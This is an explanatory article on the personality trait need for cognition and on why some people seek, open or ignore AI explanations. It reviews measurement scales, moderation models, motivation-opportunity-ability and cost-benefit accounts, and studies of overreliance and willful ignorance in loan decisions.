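# Need for cognition and individual differences in who wants AI explanations

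## What are need for cognition, cognitive engagement and moderation?

Need for cognition is a personality trait: the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Psychologists have measured it with questionnaires since the 1980s. Researchers who study how people work with artificial intelligence (AI) now use it to study why some people pay attention to AI explanations and others don't. An AI explanation is information given with an AI system's output about why the system produced it.

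Two hypothetical loan officers use a tool that recommends approving or refusing each application and briefly explains why. Ines reads in the explanation that a missed payment counted heavily against an applicant, remembers that the applicant has since settled the debt, and overrules the tool. Paul looks at the recommendation, accepts it and opens the next file. He may find this kind of thinking tedious. He may also have forty files to clear before noon, have trouble following the explanation, or have learned that it rarely adds to what he knows. His behavior would look the same in each case, but the remedy would differ. A shorter explanation might help if he is short of time, but not if he finds the thinking tedious.

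The text under the recommendation can take several forms. A feature-based explanation lists the facts that weighed most in the output, such as income or existing debt, often with a bar or number for each. An example-based explanation shows past applicants who resemble the current one and how their loans turned out. A rule-based explanation gives a condition that the case meets, for instance that the tool recommends refusal whenever repayments would exceed 40 percent of income. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the output, for instance that the tool would have recommended approval if the applicant had 3,000 euros less debt. A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences, but even a fluent one may not describe the computation that produced the output. Some of these forms take more work to read than others. Ines has to assemble the reasons herself from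 a chart of twelve features, but she can read one directly in a counterfactual, so a finding about who reads charts may not hold for counterfactuals.

### Measuring the enjoyment of thinking

The phrase "need for cognition" dates from the 1950s, when the psychologist Arthur Cohen and his colleagues used it for a need to make experience meaningful and well structured. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty gave it its present sense in 1982. By "need" they meant a tendency, not a lack that causes distress, and they later included the trait in their theory of persuasion, the elaboration likelihood model. *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* (Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf, 2018) recounts that Cacioppo and Petty wrote 45 statements and kept the 34 that separated university faculty, whom they expected to score high, from assembly-line workers, whom they expected to score low.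 The two groups also differ in schooling, so education might explain some of what the scale appears to predict.

Most later research uses the 18-item form that Cacioppo, Petty and Kao (1984) described in *The efficient assessment of need for cognition*. Its scores correlate at .95 with those of the long version. (A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) In 2018 Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues shortened the scale further, to six items, which took people about 43 seconds on average instead of 115. However, they cite an unpublished study in which a two-item version failed to detect a difference between high and low scorers that longer versions reliably did.

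People rate how characteristic each statement is of them, from 1 (extremely uncharacteristic) to 5 (extremely characteristic). One statement is about preferring complex problems to simple ones. Another, which is scored in reverse, is that thinking is no fun. The copy of the scale hosted by Wabash College also includes a statement closely related to AI explanations, about being content that something does its job without caring how or why it works. Someone who rejects that statement has more or less said that they want explanations, so a correlation between the 18-item score and wanting AI explanations could be partly due to overlapping content. The six-item form omits this statement.

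Nine of the 18 items are reverse-scored, according to the *NFC* page of Testable, an online testing platform. The researcher subtracts each answer to these items from 6, so that a higher score always means more enjoyment of thinking. If Paul gives a 2 to the statement about preferring complex problems and a 4 to the one about thinking being no fun, he scores 2 on the first and 6 − 4 = 2 on the second. The total ranges from 18 to 90. Many studies instead report the average per item, which ranges from 1 to 5.

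"Low need for cognition" usually means low relative to the sample, which can mislead readers. The item means reported by Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues average about 3.6 for their 821 American participants and 3.4 for their 476 British ones, both above the midpoint of 3. If a researcher splits such a sample in half, the "low" group will include many people who, on balance, say they like to think.

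Need for cognition is fairly stable but not fixed. *Becoming a “Hungry Mind”* (2024), a study of adolescents, cites earlier work in which children's scores correlated at .56 with their scores a year later, and older teenagers' scores correlated at .59 over two and a half years.

### What the trait is related to

Among the broad personality traits, need for cognition is most closely related to openness to experience, which covers curiosity, imagination and interest in ideas. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues found a correlation of .45 between openness and the six-item scale in 299 British adults. In the same sample, scores on the scale also correlated at .30 with education and at .26 with the cognitive reflection test, three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong.

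Need for cognition is only weakly related to intelligence. *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* (Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues, 2025) pooled several decades of studies. Need for cognition correlated at .19 with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through new problems, and at .24 with crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge. When combined with typical intellectual engagement, a nearly identical trait, it correlated at .15 with working memory capacity, the amount a person can hold in mind while using it.

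A correlation of .19 means that each measure accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in the other. If the two jointly follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people with above-average need for cognition also have above-average fluid intelligence, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Many people enjoy thinking hard without being especially good at it, or the reverse. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that the correlation is weak partly because people report what they typically do on the questionnaire, whereas an intelligence test measures the best they can do on one occasion, often under time pressure.

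Need for cognition and intelligence may still strengthen each other over the years. Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, tested 341 German students twice, a year apart. Higher need for cognition at the start predicted larger gains in fluid intelligence, and higher fluid intelligence predicted larger gains in need for cognition. If a study of AI users measures only one of the two, researchers can easily attribute the other's effect to it.

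### Engagement, load and ability

Need for cognition is a trait that describes a person across many situations, while cognitive engagement is the mental effort a person puts into examining a particular AI output or explanation. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, contrast passively following a recommendation with critically examining it and comparing it with one's own knowledge. The trait makes engagement more likely but does not guarantee it. The encyclopedia article *Need for Cognition* says that people low in the trait can match the thinking of high scorers when a situation strongly calls for effort, and that high scorers may hold back when little is required. For example, a reviewer low in the trait might study an AI's explanation closely if the applicant were his sister.

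Engagement is hard to observe, and Gajos and Mamykina inferred it from learning. Their participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, with help from a simulated AI assistant, and later answered a fresh question that turned on the same fact about food. The researchers scored improvement as a share of the improvement still possible:

(later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

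Someone who rises from 50 to 70 percent correct thus scores 0.4. When performance falls, Gajos and Mamykina divide the change by the first score instead. In one experiment, with 251 people, the assistant gave both a recommendation and a one-sentence explanation. Decisions improved while the help was on the screen, but people did not learn significantly more than those who had no AI help and were told only whether their answers were right (0.206 against 0.189). In another experiment, with 221 people, the assistant gave only the explanation and left the decision to the participant. Learning was 0.342, against 0.138 for people told only whether their answers were right. Gajos and Mamykina attribute the gain to deeper engagement, since people had to work out what the explanation implied. That is plausible, but they did not measure engagement directly, and the screen in the second design also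 drew more attention to the explanation.

Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its display place on limited working memory at a given moment. It rises when Paul has to compare twelve bars while remembering an applicant's history, and it falls when the tool shows him only two. Cognitive ability is how well a person can reason when trying, and researchers measure it with performance tests, not questionnaires. Working memory capacity belongs to the person, while the load on it comes from the task. A person can therefore fail to use an explanation because they lack interest, spare capacity at that moment, or skill, and a need for cognition score relates directly only to interest. Oiknine, Pollard and colleagues (2021) note in *Need for Cognition Is Positively Related to Promotion Focus* that the score predicts a tendency to engage in effortful thinking, not success at a task as such.

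### Wanting, opening, liking and benefiting

The question "Do people value explanations?" can refer to at least four outcomes. Stated demand is how important people say an explanation is to them. Observed demand is whether they open, read or pay for one when they have the choice. Liking is how favorably they rate an explanation, or the tool that provides it, after using it. Benefit is how much the explanation improves decisions, understanding or learning when these are measured.

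Any of these can occur without the others. Paul may say in a survey that banks must explain their decisions but never open an explanation. Ines may enjoy a well-designed chart without making better decisions. People can also benefit in one way but not another. In the nutrition experiments, a recommendation with an explanation improved decisions but did not change learning.

Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. Studies need to measure it separately because average accuracy can hide it. Suppose the loan tool errs on 10 applications in 100. An officer who accepts every recommendation will be right 90 percent of the time but will also follow all 10 errors. Researchers can observe overreliance only when the AI is wrong, so a study needs to include such cases. Gajos and Mamykina made their simulated assistant correct every time, which suited a study of learning but meant they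 could not measure overreliance.

### How a trait can change the effect of an explanation

A moderator is a variable that changes the size or direction of another variable's effect. Oiknine and colleagues describe an example from outside AI, in which need for cognition moderated the effect of how a decision problem was worded. People low in need for cognition changed their answers with the wording, while people high in it answered consistently.

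For AI explanations, the standard model is

Y = b0 + b1E + b2N + b3EN

Y is the outcome, such as liking. E is 1 if the person sees an explanation and 0 if not. N is need for cognition, simplified here to 0 for low scorers and 1 for high scorers. EN is the product of E and N, so it equals 1 only for high scorers who see an explanation. The invented ratings below, of how much people like the loan tool on a seven-point scale, show what each coefficient means.

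| | No explanation | With explanation | Effect of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| High need for cognition | 4.3 | 5.1 | 0.8 |

Low scorers rate the tool 4.0 without an explanation (b0), and the explanation raises their rating by 0.2 (b1). Without an explanation, high scorers rate the tool 0.3 points higher than low scorers do (b2). The explanation raises high scorers' rating by 0.8. The moderation (b3) is the difference between the two effects, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With groups of equal size, a study that ignored the trait would report an average effect of 0.5, which is too high for low scorers and too low for high scorers. Moderation can also reverse an effect. If b3 were −0.6, the explanation would lower high scorers' rating by 0.4, since 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

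b2 is easy to mistake for b3. If high scorers rate every version of a tool more favorably, need for cognition predicts liking, but that is no reason to offer explanations to high scorers in particular. The model for observed demand is simpler. People can open an explanation only when one is available, so E is the same for everyone and the only question is whether opening rates rise with N.

Researchers often keep the full questionnaire score instead of splitting people into two groups. The effect of an explanation for a given person is then b1 + b3N. Nobody scores 0 on a scale from 1 to 5, so analysts usually subtract the sample average from N first. This makes b1 the effect for a person with average need for cognition.

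Gajos and Mamykina combined their explanation-only experiment with its replication and divided the participants at 3.25 on a four-item version of the scale. With the AI explanation alone, high scorers learned more than low scorers (.388 against .255). The groups did not differ significantly in the two comparison conditions, where people answered unaided and then received feedback. A positive b3 would produce this pattern, but the researchers compared the groups within each condition and did not estimate b3 itself, which usually takes a larger sample to estimate precisely than a simple difference does. Low scorers probably gained from the explanations too, though less, since their .255 is well above the .138 that participants in the original experiment learned from simple feedback.

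## Why would one person want an AI explanation and another not?

Some people, when discussing automated decisions, say that wanting explanations is part of who they are. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) mostly gave practical reasons for wanting explanations, such as detecting errors or exposing discrimination in hiring, but a few cited a general personal preference. Participants also gave reasons why an explanation might be unnecessary. A designer can't tell from such a stated preference when it will matter, and AI research offers little theory to help. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a theory paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes work on how people interpret AI systems and their explanations as largely atheoretical.

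Older research on persuasion, effort and curiosity offers three accounts. In the motivation-opportunity-ability framework, people process information only as far as they want to, have the chance to and are able to. In a cost-benefit account, people read an explanation when the errors they expect to catch are worth the effort. According to research on information-seeking, people also seek or avoid information because of how they expect it to make them feel, and seek it because they want to understand.

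### Motivation, opportunity and ability

The framework grew out of the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of how messages change attitudes. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) use "elaboration" to mean careful thinking about the information that bears on an issue. The amount ranges from no thought at all to scrutiny of every argument, depending on a person's motivation and ability to think the message through. Motivation depends on personal relevance, responsibility and need for cognition. Ability depends on distraction, prior knowledge and how comprehensible the message is. Someone who lacks either may still form an opinion, but from a simple cue such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments.

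Ines, the loan officer, takes what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route when she checks the tool's reasons against what she knows. Paul takes the peripheral route if he accepts a recommendation because the bank bought the tool from a respected firm. An explanation can also serve as a cue. Paul may trust the tool more because its twelve neat bars look thorough, even if he reads none of them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research suggesting that the mere presence of an explanation increases trust, in which case people can like explanations they do not read.

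Petty and Cacioppo treat distraction as a matter of ability. In marketing, MacInnis, Moorman and Jaworski (1991) placed it under a separate condition, opportunity, in *Enhancing and Measuring Consumers' Motivation, Opportunity, and Ability to Process Brand Information*. They define motivation as the desire or readiness to process the information in an advertisement, opportunity as freedom from distraction and from limits on exposure time, and ability as skill in interpreting the information, which rests on prior knowledge. This distinction is useful for AI explanations because ten more minutes helps a loan officer who is short of time but does little for one who doesn't know what a debt-to-income ratio is.

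MacInnis and colleagues also point out that deeper processing makes attitudes stronger and more lasting, but not more favorable. Whether people approve depends largely on how compelling the content is. Someone who reads a weak AI explanation carefully could therefore like it less than someone who glances at it, so high ratings are poor evidence that people read the explanation.

The framework is incomplete without a rule for how the three conditions combine. *Teams and Project Performance* (Dasí, Pedersen and colleagues, 2021) describes three possibilities. In an additive model, each condition contributes separately, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of another. In a multiplicative model, each condition strengthens the effect of the others. In a constraining-factor model, the lowest of the three limits the result, so raising either of the others achieves little.

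The invented scores below show how far the predictions diverge. Suppose motivation, opportunity and ability each run from 0 to 1, and a campaign raises two officers' motivation from 0.5 to 0.7. Both officers have an ability of 0.8, but the rushed one has an opportunity of 0.2 and the unhurried one 0.9. In this example, the additive version averages the three scores, the multiplicative version multiplies them, and the scarcest-factor version takes the lowest.

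| Version | Rushed officer's engagement | Unhurried officer's engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.50 → 0.57 | 0.73 → 0.80 |
| Multiplicative | 0.08 → 0.11 | 0.36 → 0.50 |
| Scarcest factor | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.50 → 0.70 |

In the additive version, the campaign helps both officers equally. In the multiplicative version, it helps the unhurried officer more than four times as much as the rushed one, and in the scarcest-factor version it doesn't help the rushed officer at all. Since need for cognition is a form of motivation, the same reasoning applies to it. If the additive version is right, need for cognition should predict engagement about equally well in a busy office and a quiet one. If either of the other versions is right, a study of hurried people could find no effect of the trait even though it matters a good deal when people have time.

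Evidence from workplaces does not settle which version is best. Siemsen, Roth and Balasubramanian (2008) found in *How motivation, opportunity, and ability drive knowledge sharing* that the scarcest-factor version fitted data on employees' knowledge sharing better than the multiplicative one. Dasí and colleagues compared all three on 285 projects at a Brazilian cement company, with financial gain as the outcome. The multiplicative version did best across all projects, accounting for about 14 percent of the variation against 11 percent for the scarcest-factor version. It accounted for about 40 percent among complex projects. No version clearly won among simple projects, although a shortage of ability seemed to act as a bottleneck. A one-sentence rationale might resemble a simple project and a twelve-feature chart a complex one, but the analogy is weak because the study covered teams of cement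 workers rather than individuals at a screen.

The scarcest-factor version also has a measurement problem, because calling time a person's scarcest factor means comparing amounts of time with amounts of interest and skill. Dasí and colleagues made this comparison by expressing each score relative to the sample average. An officer could then count as short of motivation merely because others in the sample are unusually keen, even if the officer is motivated enough to read an explanation.

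*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a direct test of the framework on AI explanations. The researchers randomly assigned 698 American adults to one of six written scenarios, including a refused loan, a medical diagnosis, a predicted traffic delay and a film recommendation. Participants rated one statement each for motivation (whether they needed to investigate the reasons), opportunity (whether they had enough time) and ability (whether they had the necessary knowledge). They then ranked six styles of explanation.

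The situation affected all three ratings in the expected direction. People reported more motivation when the AI had refused a loan or found a high medical risk than when it had recommended a film. They felt less able to understand the medical cases and reported less opportunity in the traffic scenario. Links with personal style were much weaker. People who described their decisions as logical and systematic, which is related to need for cognition but not the same thing, reported slightly more motivation, opportunity and ability, with standardized coefficients between 0.07 and 0.12. (A coefficient of 0.1 means that a difference of one standard deviation in style goes with a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation in the rating.)

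These ratings had only scattered links with which explanations people preferred. For example, people who felt less able were somewhat more likely to find one kind of example-based explanation useful. The best predictor was how much people said an explanation had improved their understanding. However, Ahn and colleagues showed everyone all six explanations, so nobody could decline one, and they did not compare the additive, multiplicative and scarcest-factor versions. The claim that the framework predicts who will open an AI explanation remains an inference.

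### Weighing the effort against the gain

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance on AI often results from a strategic choice, though not necessarily a conscious one, whereas many researchers have attributed it to cognitive bias or misplaced trust. A person who receives AI advice can accept it, check it with the help of the explanation, or do the task alone. Accepting takes almost no effort but exposes the person to the AI's errors. People choose whichever strategy seems to offer the best balance of benefits and drawbacks.

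A simple calculation, which illustrates the idea and is not a formula from Vasconcelos and colleagues, shows what follows. Let p be the chance of error that a person attributes to the AI, L the loss from following a wrong recommendation, d the chance that reading the explanation reveals an error if there is one, and c the effort of reading, in the same units as L. Someone who accepts without reading expects to lose p × L. Someone who reads still misses a share 1 − d of the errors and also pays the effort, so the expected loss is p × L × (1 − d) + c. Reading is the better choice when

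p × L × d > c

The left side is the expected gain from reading. In the table, Ines finds reading fairly easy (c = 0.5) and Paul finds it tedious (c = 1.5).

| Situation | p | L | d | Expected gain | Ines reads? | Paul reads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Uninformative explanation | 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | No | No |
| More accurate AI | 0.02 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | No | No |
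| More accurate AI, larger loss | 0.02 | 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes | No |

At the starting point, Ines reads the explanation and Paul skips it only because reading takes him more effort. When the explanation seldom reveals errors, neither reads it, and a manager who made them read would achieve little, because each would spend at least 0.5 in effort to avoid an expected loss of 0.2. The designer would do better to improve the explanation. People also have less reason to read when the AI is more accurate. If errors become ten times rarer, the possible loss has to be ten times larger to make reading equally worthwhile. As AI systems improve, people may therefore read fewer explanations for this reason rather than out of laziness, although the remaining errors can still be serious.

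The calculation also predicts that personal traits will matter only when the expected gain is moderate. Ines and Paul behave differently only when it lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Below that range neither reads the explanation, and above it both do. A study with trivial or very high stakes could therefore find that need for cognition has no effect on reading.

Each quantity can differ between people. Paul may think the tool more reliable than it is, which lowers his p. He may know too little about lending to spot a bad reason, which lowers his d. He may also bear only part of the loss. If a bad loan costs the bank 10 but Paul only 2, his gain at the starting point falls from 1.0 to 0.2, and he would skip the explanation even if reading it were as easy for him as for Ines. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that people perceive effort and benefits differently, but they predict averages over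 many people.

The account predicts that explanations, compared with recommendations alone, will reduce overreliance more on hard tasks than on easy ones, because hard tasks are laborious to check without help. Overreliance should also fall when explanations are easier to understand and when correct answers earn more money. People should value explanations more when the task is harder and when the explanations are easier to read. Their five maze-solving experiments, with 731 people in total, broadly support the account.

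Earlier studies often found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that reading the explanations in those studies took about as much effort as doing the task. In one task, people could either read a passage and answer a question about it, or read an AI's written explanation of the answer. The short inequality above leaves out the option of working alone. Suppose that at the starting point Ines could check an application herself with an effort of 1.0 and catch every error. She would avoid an expected loss of 2.0 and come out 1.0 ahead, compared with 0.5 from reading the explanation. So people who enjoy thinking might sometimes skip an explanation because they would rather work the problem out themselves.

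The inequality also omits the chance that reading leads someone to reject good advice. Suppose this happens 5 percent of the time when the AI is right, and each rejection also loses 10. At the starting point, the expected gain falls from 1.0 to 0.6, since 0.8 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.4. With the more accurate AI, it falls from 0.1 to about −0.4. Reading would then do harm on average even if it took no effort, because the AI would give far more correct recommendations to reject than wrong ones to catch.

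People can use earlier explanations to judge how informative a new one will be, which helps answer the objection that they cannot know this before reading it. Paul, for example, may skip explanations because a hundred earlier ones told him nothing new. A harder objection is that the account can fit almost any behavior after the fact. If someone skips an explanation, a researcher can always suppose that reading it would have taken a lot of effort or that the person thought an error was unlikely. Researchers can test the account only if they vary these quantities or measure them separately from whether people read the explanation.

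In *EUCA* (2021), a study of what end users want from AI explanations, participants were less motivated to check an explanation when the AI's prediction matched what they expected. One said they might "not even waste my time" on it. This fits the cost-benefit account, because agreement makes an error seem less likely. But a few participants still wanted explanations of predictions they accepted. One wanted reasons to justify a house price to someone who thought it too high. Another, imagining a predicted diabetes risk of 80 percent, wanted to know which parts of their health record mattered most, so that they could change something. Neither was trying to catch an error, so a cost-benefit account that considers only AI errors can't explain why they wanted explanations.

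### Wanting to act, to feel better and to understand

Sharot and Sunstein (2020), in *How People Decide What They Want to Know*, propose that people estimate how information will affect their actions, feelings and understanding, and combine the estimates into an overall value. The instrumental motive is to make better decisions or act more effectively. The hedonic motive is to feel better, which draws people toward expected good news and away from bad. The cognitive motive is to understand the world better, especially the subjects a person often thinks about. Each estimate can be positive, zero or negative, and people avoid the information if the total is negative.

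*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) applies this account to AI explanations. It is a position paper without new data, so its examples are possibilities and not findings. In one example, a person using an AI assistant for financial planning skips the passages marked "limitations" or "assumptions" because reading them would cause anxiety. Under the cost-benefit calculation, anyone who could easily read those passages and stood to lose money should read them.

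Someone may skip an explanation because reading it takes too much effort or because they would rather not know what it says. Suppose, using invented values, that an explanation has an instrumental value of 0.1 for both loan officers, Ines and Paul, and takes each of them an effort of 0.5 to read. Ines is curious about how the tool weighs debts, which adds a cognitive value of 0.8, so she gains 0.4 overall and reads it. Paul has already approved the loan and fears finding out that he made a mistake, which adds a hedonic value of −0.3. The explanation is worth −0.2 to him before counting effort, so he would decline to read it even if it took no effort.

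Beretta and Rinzivillo also argue that people misjudge these values in predictable ways. Some of the biases they list would distort the quantities in the cost-benefit calculation. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, makes checking seem pointless. The illusion of knowledge makes people underestimate how much an explanation would change their view. For example, after weeks with an AI assistant, a user may stop reading its explanations because they feel sure they know how it works, when they have only picked up on superficial patterns. The simple calculation doesn't account for impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how bad one will feel, which affects the hedonic motive.

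People can also seek too many explanations. Beretta and Rinzivillo describe a user who keeps asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome. The user believes that understanding the prediction will make it possible to change the outcome, but the outcome depends on events outside the user's control. This user would request many explanations and get almost no benefit from them, so a study that counted every opened explanation as a success would be wrong in this case.

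People may differ in which motive matters most to them. According to Neuroscience News' *Whether People Inform Themselves or Remain Ignorant Is Due to Three Factors*, Sharot and her colleagues found that most people mainly consider one of three things: their feelings, the usefulness of the information, or how often they think about the subject. The research covered information in general, such as facts about one's genes, and not AI explanations. Beretta and Rinzivillo leave open how different users weigh the motives when the information comes from an AI system.

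Need for cognition is closest to the cognitive motive, but it is more general. In Sharot and Sunstein's account, the cognitive motive depends on the subject, so someone who often thinks about house prices will want to know how an AI system estimates them. A person could score high on the need for cognition questionnaire and still have no interest in why an app recommended a film.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

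The accounts overlap, partly because "motivation" can include the size of a loss, the hope of good news and the enjoyment of thinking. They still make some conflicting predictions, mainly about observed demand, but they predict less about stated demand. In the cost-benefit calculation, for instance, someone who expects a gain of 0.1 from an explanation that takes 0.5 in effort to read can truthfully call it useful and never open it.

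Paying people more for correct decisions when they are short of time would help to separate the cost-benefit account from the scarcest-factor version of the framework. In the cost-benefit account, time pressure raises the effort of reading, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. If time pressure raised Paul's effort from 1.5 to 4, he would still read once the loss exceeded 40, with p at 0.2 and d at 0.5. In the scarcest-factor version, extra pay should hardly change his reading, because it raises only his motivation and he lacks time. The time limit would have to make reading difficult but not impossible, since both accounts predict that nobody will read if there is no time to do so. Testing people who lack skill instead of time would be less informative. If Paul cannot recognize an error in the explanation, d is close to zero, and the cost-benefit account also predicts that extra pay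 will not make him read.

Researchers could isolate the hedonic motive by offering explanations of good and bad news that are equally useful and equally easy to read. Comparing approved and refused loan applicants would not be enough, because refused applicants can also use an explanation to improve their next application. If nobody could reapply or appeal, a remaining difference between the two groups in how many people opened the explanation would suggest that feelings played a role. It would be stronger evidence if people gave up money to avoid seeing an explanation, because neither effort nor indifference could account for that choice.

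Researchers could also remove every practical use for an explanation by telling people that the AI's answer is correct, that the decision is final and that no similar case will follow. With p at zero, nobody should read an explanation that takes any effort, unless reading is its own reward. *The demand for and avoidance of information* cites several experiments outside AI in which people accepted real costs to satisfy their curiosity about things they could not use. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention such intrinsic rewards but leave them out of their experiments. A supporter of the cost-benefit account could add them by letting c fall below zero for people who enjoy reading explanations, but would then need to measure that enjoyment beforehand, for example with a need for cognition score.

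If some people still read under those conditions, they might be interested in the subject or enjoy the thinking. An experimenter could offer each participant four explanations, one simple and one demanding on a subject they often think about, and one of each on a subject they rarely think about. If the cognitive motive explains their choices, people should choose the familiar subject even when its explanation is simple. If need for cognition explains them, high scorers should choose demanding explanations more often than low scorers do, whatever the subject.

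## Do people who say they want explanations look at them?

People can say in a survey that they want AI explanations without spending any time reading them. If many of those who call explanations important never open one, a trait that correlates with high importance ratings may have little to do with who reads explanations.

### What people say

Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues (2025) recruited 215 adults through a German university and a survey panel for *Working memory and the need for explainable AI*. Participants read three short stories about AI systems that detect skin cancer, set car insurance premiums and choose posts for a social media feed. For each story, they rated from 0 to 10 how important it was to them to understand how the AI made its decisions.

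The average was 7.6 for insurance, 7.3 for skin cancer and 6.2 for social media. The first two did not differ significantly, but both were significantly higher than the third. Liebherr and colleagues conclude that people want explanations more when they are personally invested in the outcome. The effect was small, with a Kendall's W of .112. This statistic ranges from 0, when people show no agreement in how they rank the scenarios, to 1, when they all rank them identically, so many participants did not share the average order.

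The researchers expected people with more working memory to want explanations more, since they can handle the mental effort more easily. Participants memorized the positions of up to six numbers on a grid, and their scores were unrelated to their ratings in all three scenarios (correlations between −.07 and .01). Self-rated intellect, a personality trait measured with four questions, correlated at .14 with the insurance rating and at about zero with the other two. That single result is weak evidence, because six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have about a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false positive.

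People who gave a high rating in one scenario tended to give high ratings in the others, with correlations between .31 and .45. They may want explanations in general, or they may favor the upper end of any scale. With only one question per scenario, we cannot separate these possibilities. A single rating also contains more random error than a longer questionnaire, which makes links with traits harder to detect. The scenarios were hypothetical, and few participants had used such systems. Only nine had used AI skin screening, and only six had used AI car insurance.

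Software researchers Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025) describe two problems with such questions in *Identifying Explanation Needs*. People offered a particular explanation tend to accept it because they see no downside, which the paper calls a "why-not mentality". Open questions avoid this but introduce hypothetical bias, because people have to imagine which explanations they might have wanted. The why-not mentality could partly explain the average rating of 6.2 out of 10 that people gave to understanding a social media feed.

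People's answers can change when they have to give up accuracy to get an explanation. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a review, describes a survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which dermatology patients gave explainability more weight than diagnostic accuracy (26.6 against 20.6 percent). But when van der Veer and colleagues asked members of British citizens' juries to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one, between 86 and 92 percent preferred accuracy in healthcare. In other areas, such as criminal justice, the jurors leaned toward explainability. The patients and jurors also differed in other ways, so the forced choice may not fully explain the contrast.

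Asking people how much they would pay for an explanation can understate their interest in it. *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) surveyed rejected applicants, who strongly wanted to know why they had failed but offered little money for their ideal explanation. Some who offered nothing wrote that employers owed them feedback as a courtesy, and one pointed out that people without a job have no money to spare. Someone who offers nothing might still read a free explanation in full.

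### What people open

Researchers can avoid these problems by recording what people do. How often people open explanations varies a good deal between studies, partly because screen designs differ. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), 91 participants could press buttons to see AI-generated evidence for and against an option in each of four tasks, and 57 of them (63 percent) opened evidence in every task. Most participants pressed both buttons within a few seconds, so some may have opened the evidence out of routine and read little of it.

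Clicks can also understate interest. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) examined a related case, the sources listed with AI search answers. Each of 394 Americans saw one of several layouts, and most did not click through to a source. Participants averaged the fewest clicks (0.32) when they could preview a source's details by hovering over it, and the most (0.85) when they had to expand a list first. People with the preview may have clicked less because they had already seen what they needed.

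Some people who skip explanations still want them available. Participants in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) used a tool for checking whether an algorithm is fair. Some moved quickly through the tutorial without opening its interactive explanations, and several of them overestimated how well they understood the tool. In feedback, participants said they valued being able to return to the explanations later. Software developers can have a similar preference. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) showed 20 students and professionals AI-written explanations of security warnings. Most preferred these to a standard tool's messages, but participants also found them too long and wanted the cause and the fix to appear only on request.

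Paul may therefore be consistent if he says that the loan tool must provide explanations and then ignores them. He may want them for the one case in fifty that a customer disputes. Importance ratings can reflect the value of having an explanation available, while opening rates reflect the value of reading it now.

### Choosing not to know

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied the choice with real loans at stake. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender. They saw profiles of two unemployed borrowers, one classed by an AI as low risk and the other as high risk, and decided how the lender should allocate $10,000 loans. They could follow the AI and favor the low-risk borrower, or override it and treat the two equally. According to the preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), a participant's answers would determine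 the loans only if a random draw selected that participant.

Chan planned to recruit 2,500 people and pay them in two ways. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the research, half received a fixed bonus of $0.50, and the other half could earn $1.00 if the loan was repaid. Many participants could then choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's risk assessment. Depending on the version, the explanation described the model in general terms, showed how much each financial fact had contributed, or showed the contributions of race and gender as well as the financial facts.

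*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that among participants given the choice, about 80 percent opted to see the AI's predictions but only about 45 percent an explanation. The two figures come from partly different groups, because Chan planned to make the prediction optional for only about a quarter of participants.

People who stood to earn a bonus when borrowers repaid were more likely to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. Altiorem puts the gap in avoiding explanations at 8.8 percentage points, and the Harvard Business School AI Institute gives about 10 points for a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for unfairness. The gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, such as whether a phone number was odd or even. It also shrank when Chan described the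 explanation as purely financial. Effort probably doesn't explain this pattern, since an explanation that mentions phone numbers takes about as long to read as one that mentions race.

Participants with the repayment bonus had a reason to avoid explanations. When an explanation showed that the AI had counted race and gender against a borrower, people were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move toward treating the borrowers equally, which could cost them their bonus. Without the explanation, they could follow the AI without facing the question of discrimination. Chan calls this willful ignorance. It resembles the hedonic motive, the wish to avoid unpleasant information, but it involves both money and self-image.

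Other participants did not accept ignorance as an excuse. They could pay one cent for each dollar they took from another participant's bonus. According to Altiorem, they took an average of 13.3 percent of earnings from decision-makers who had the repayment bonus and accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51 percent higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a part.

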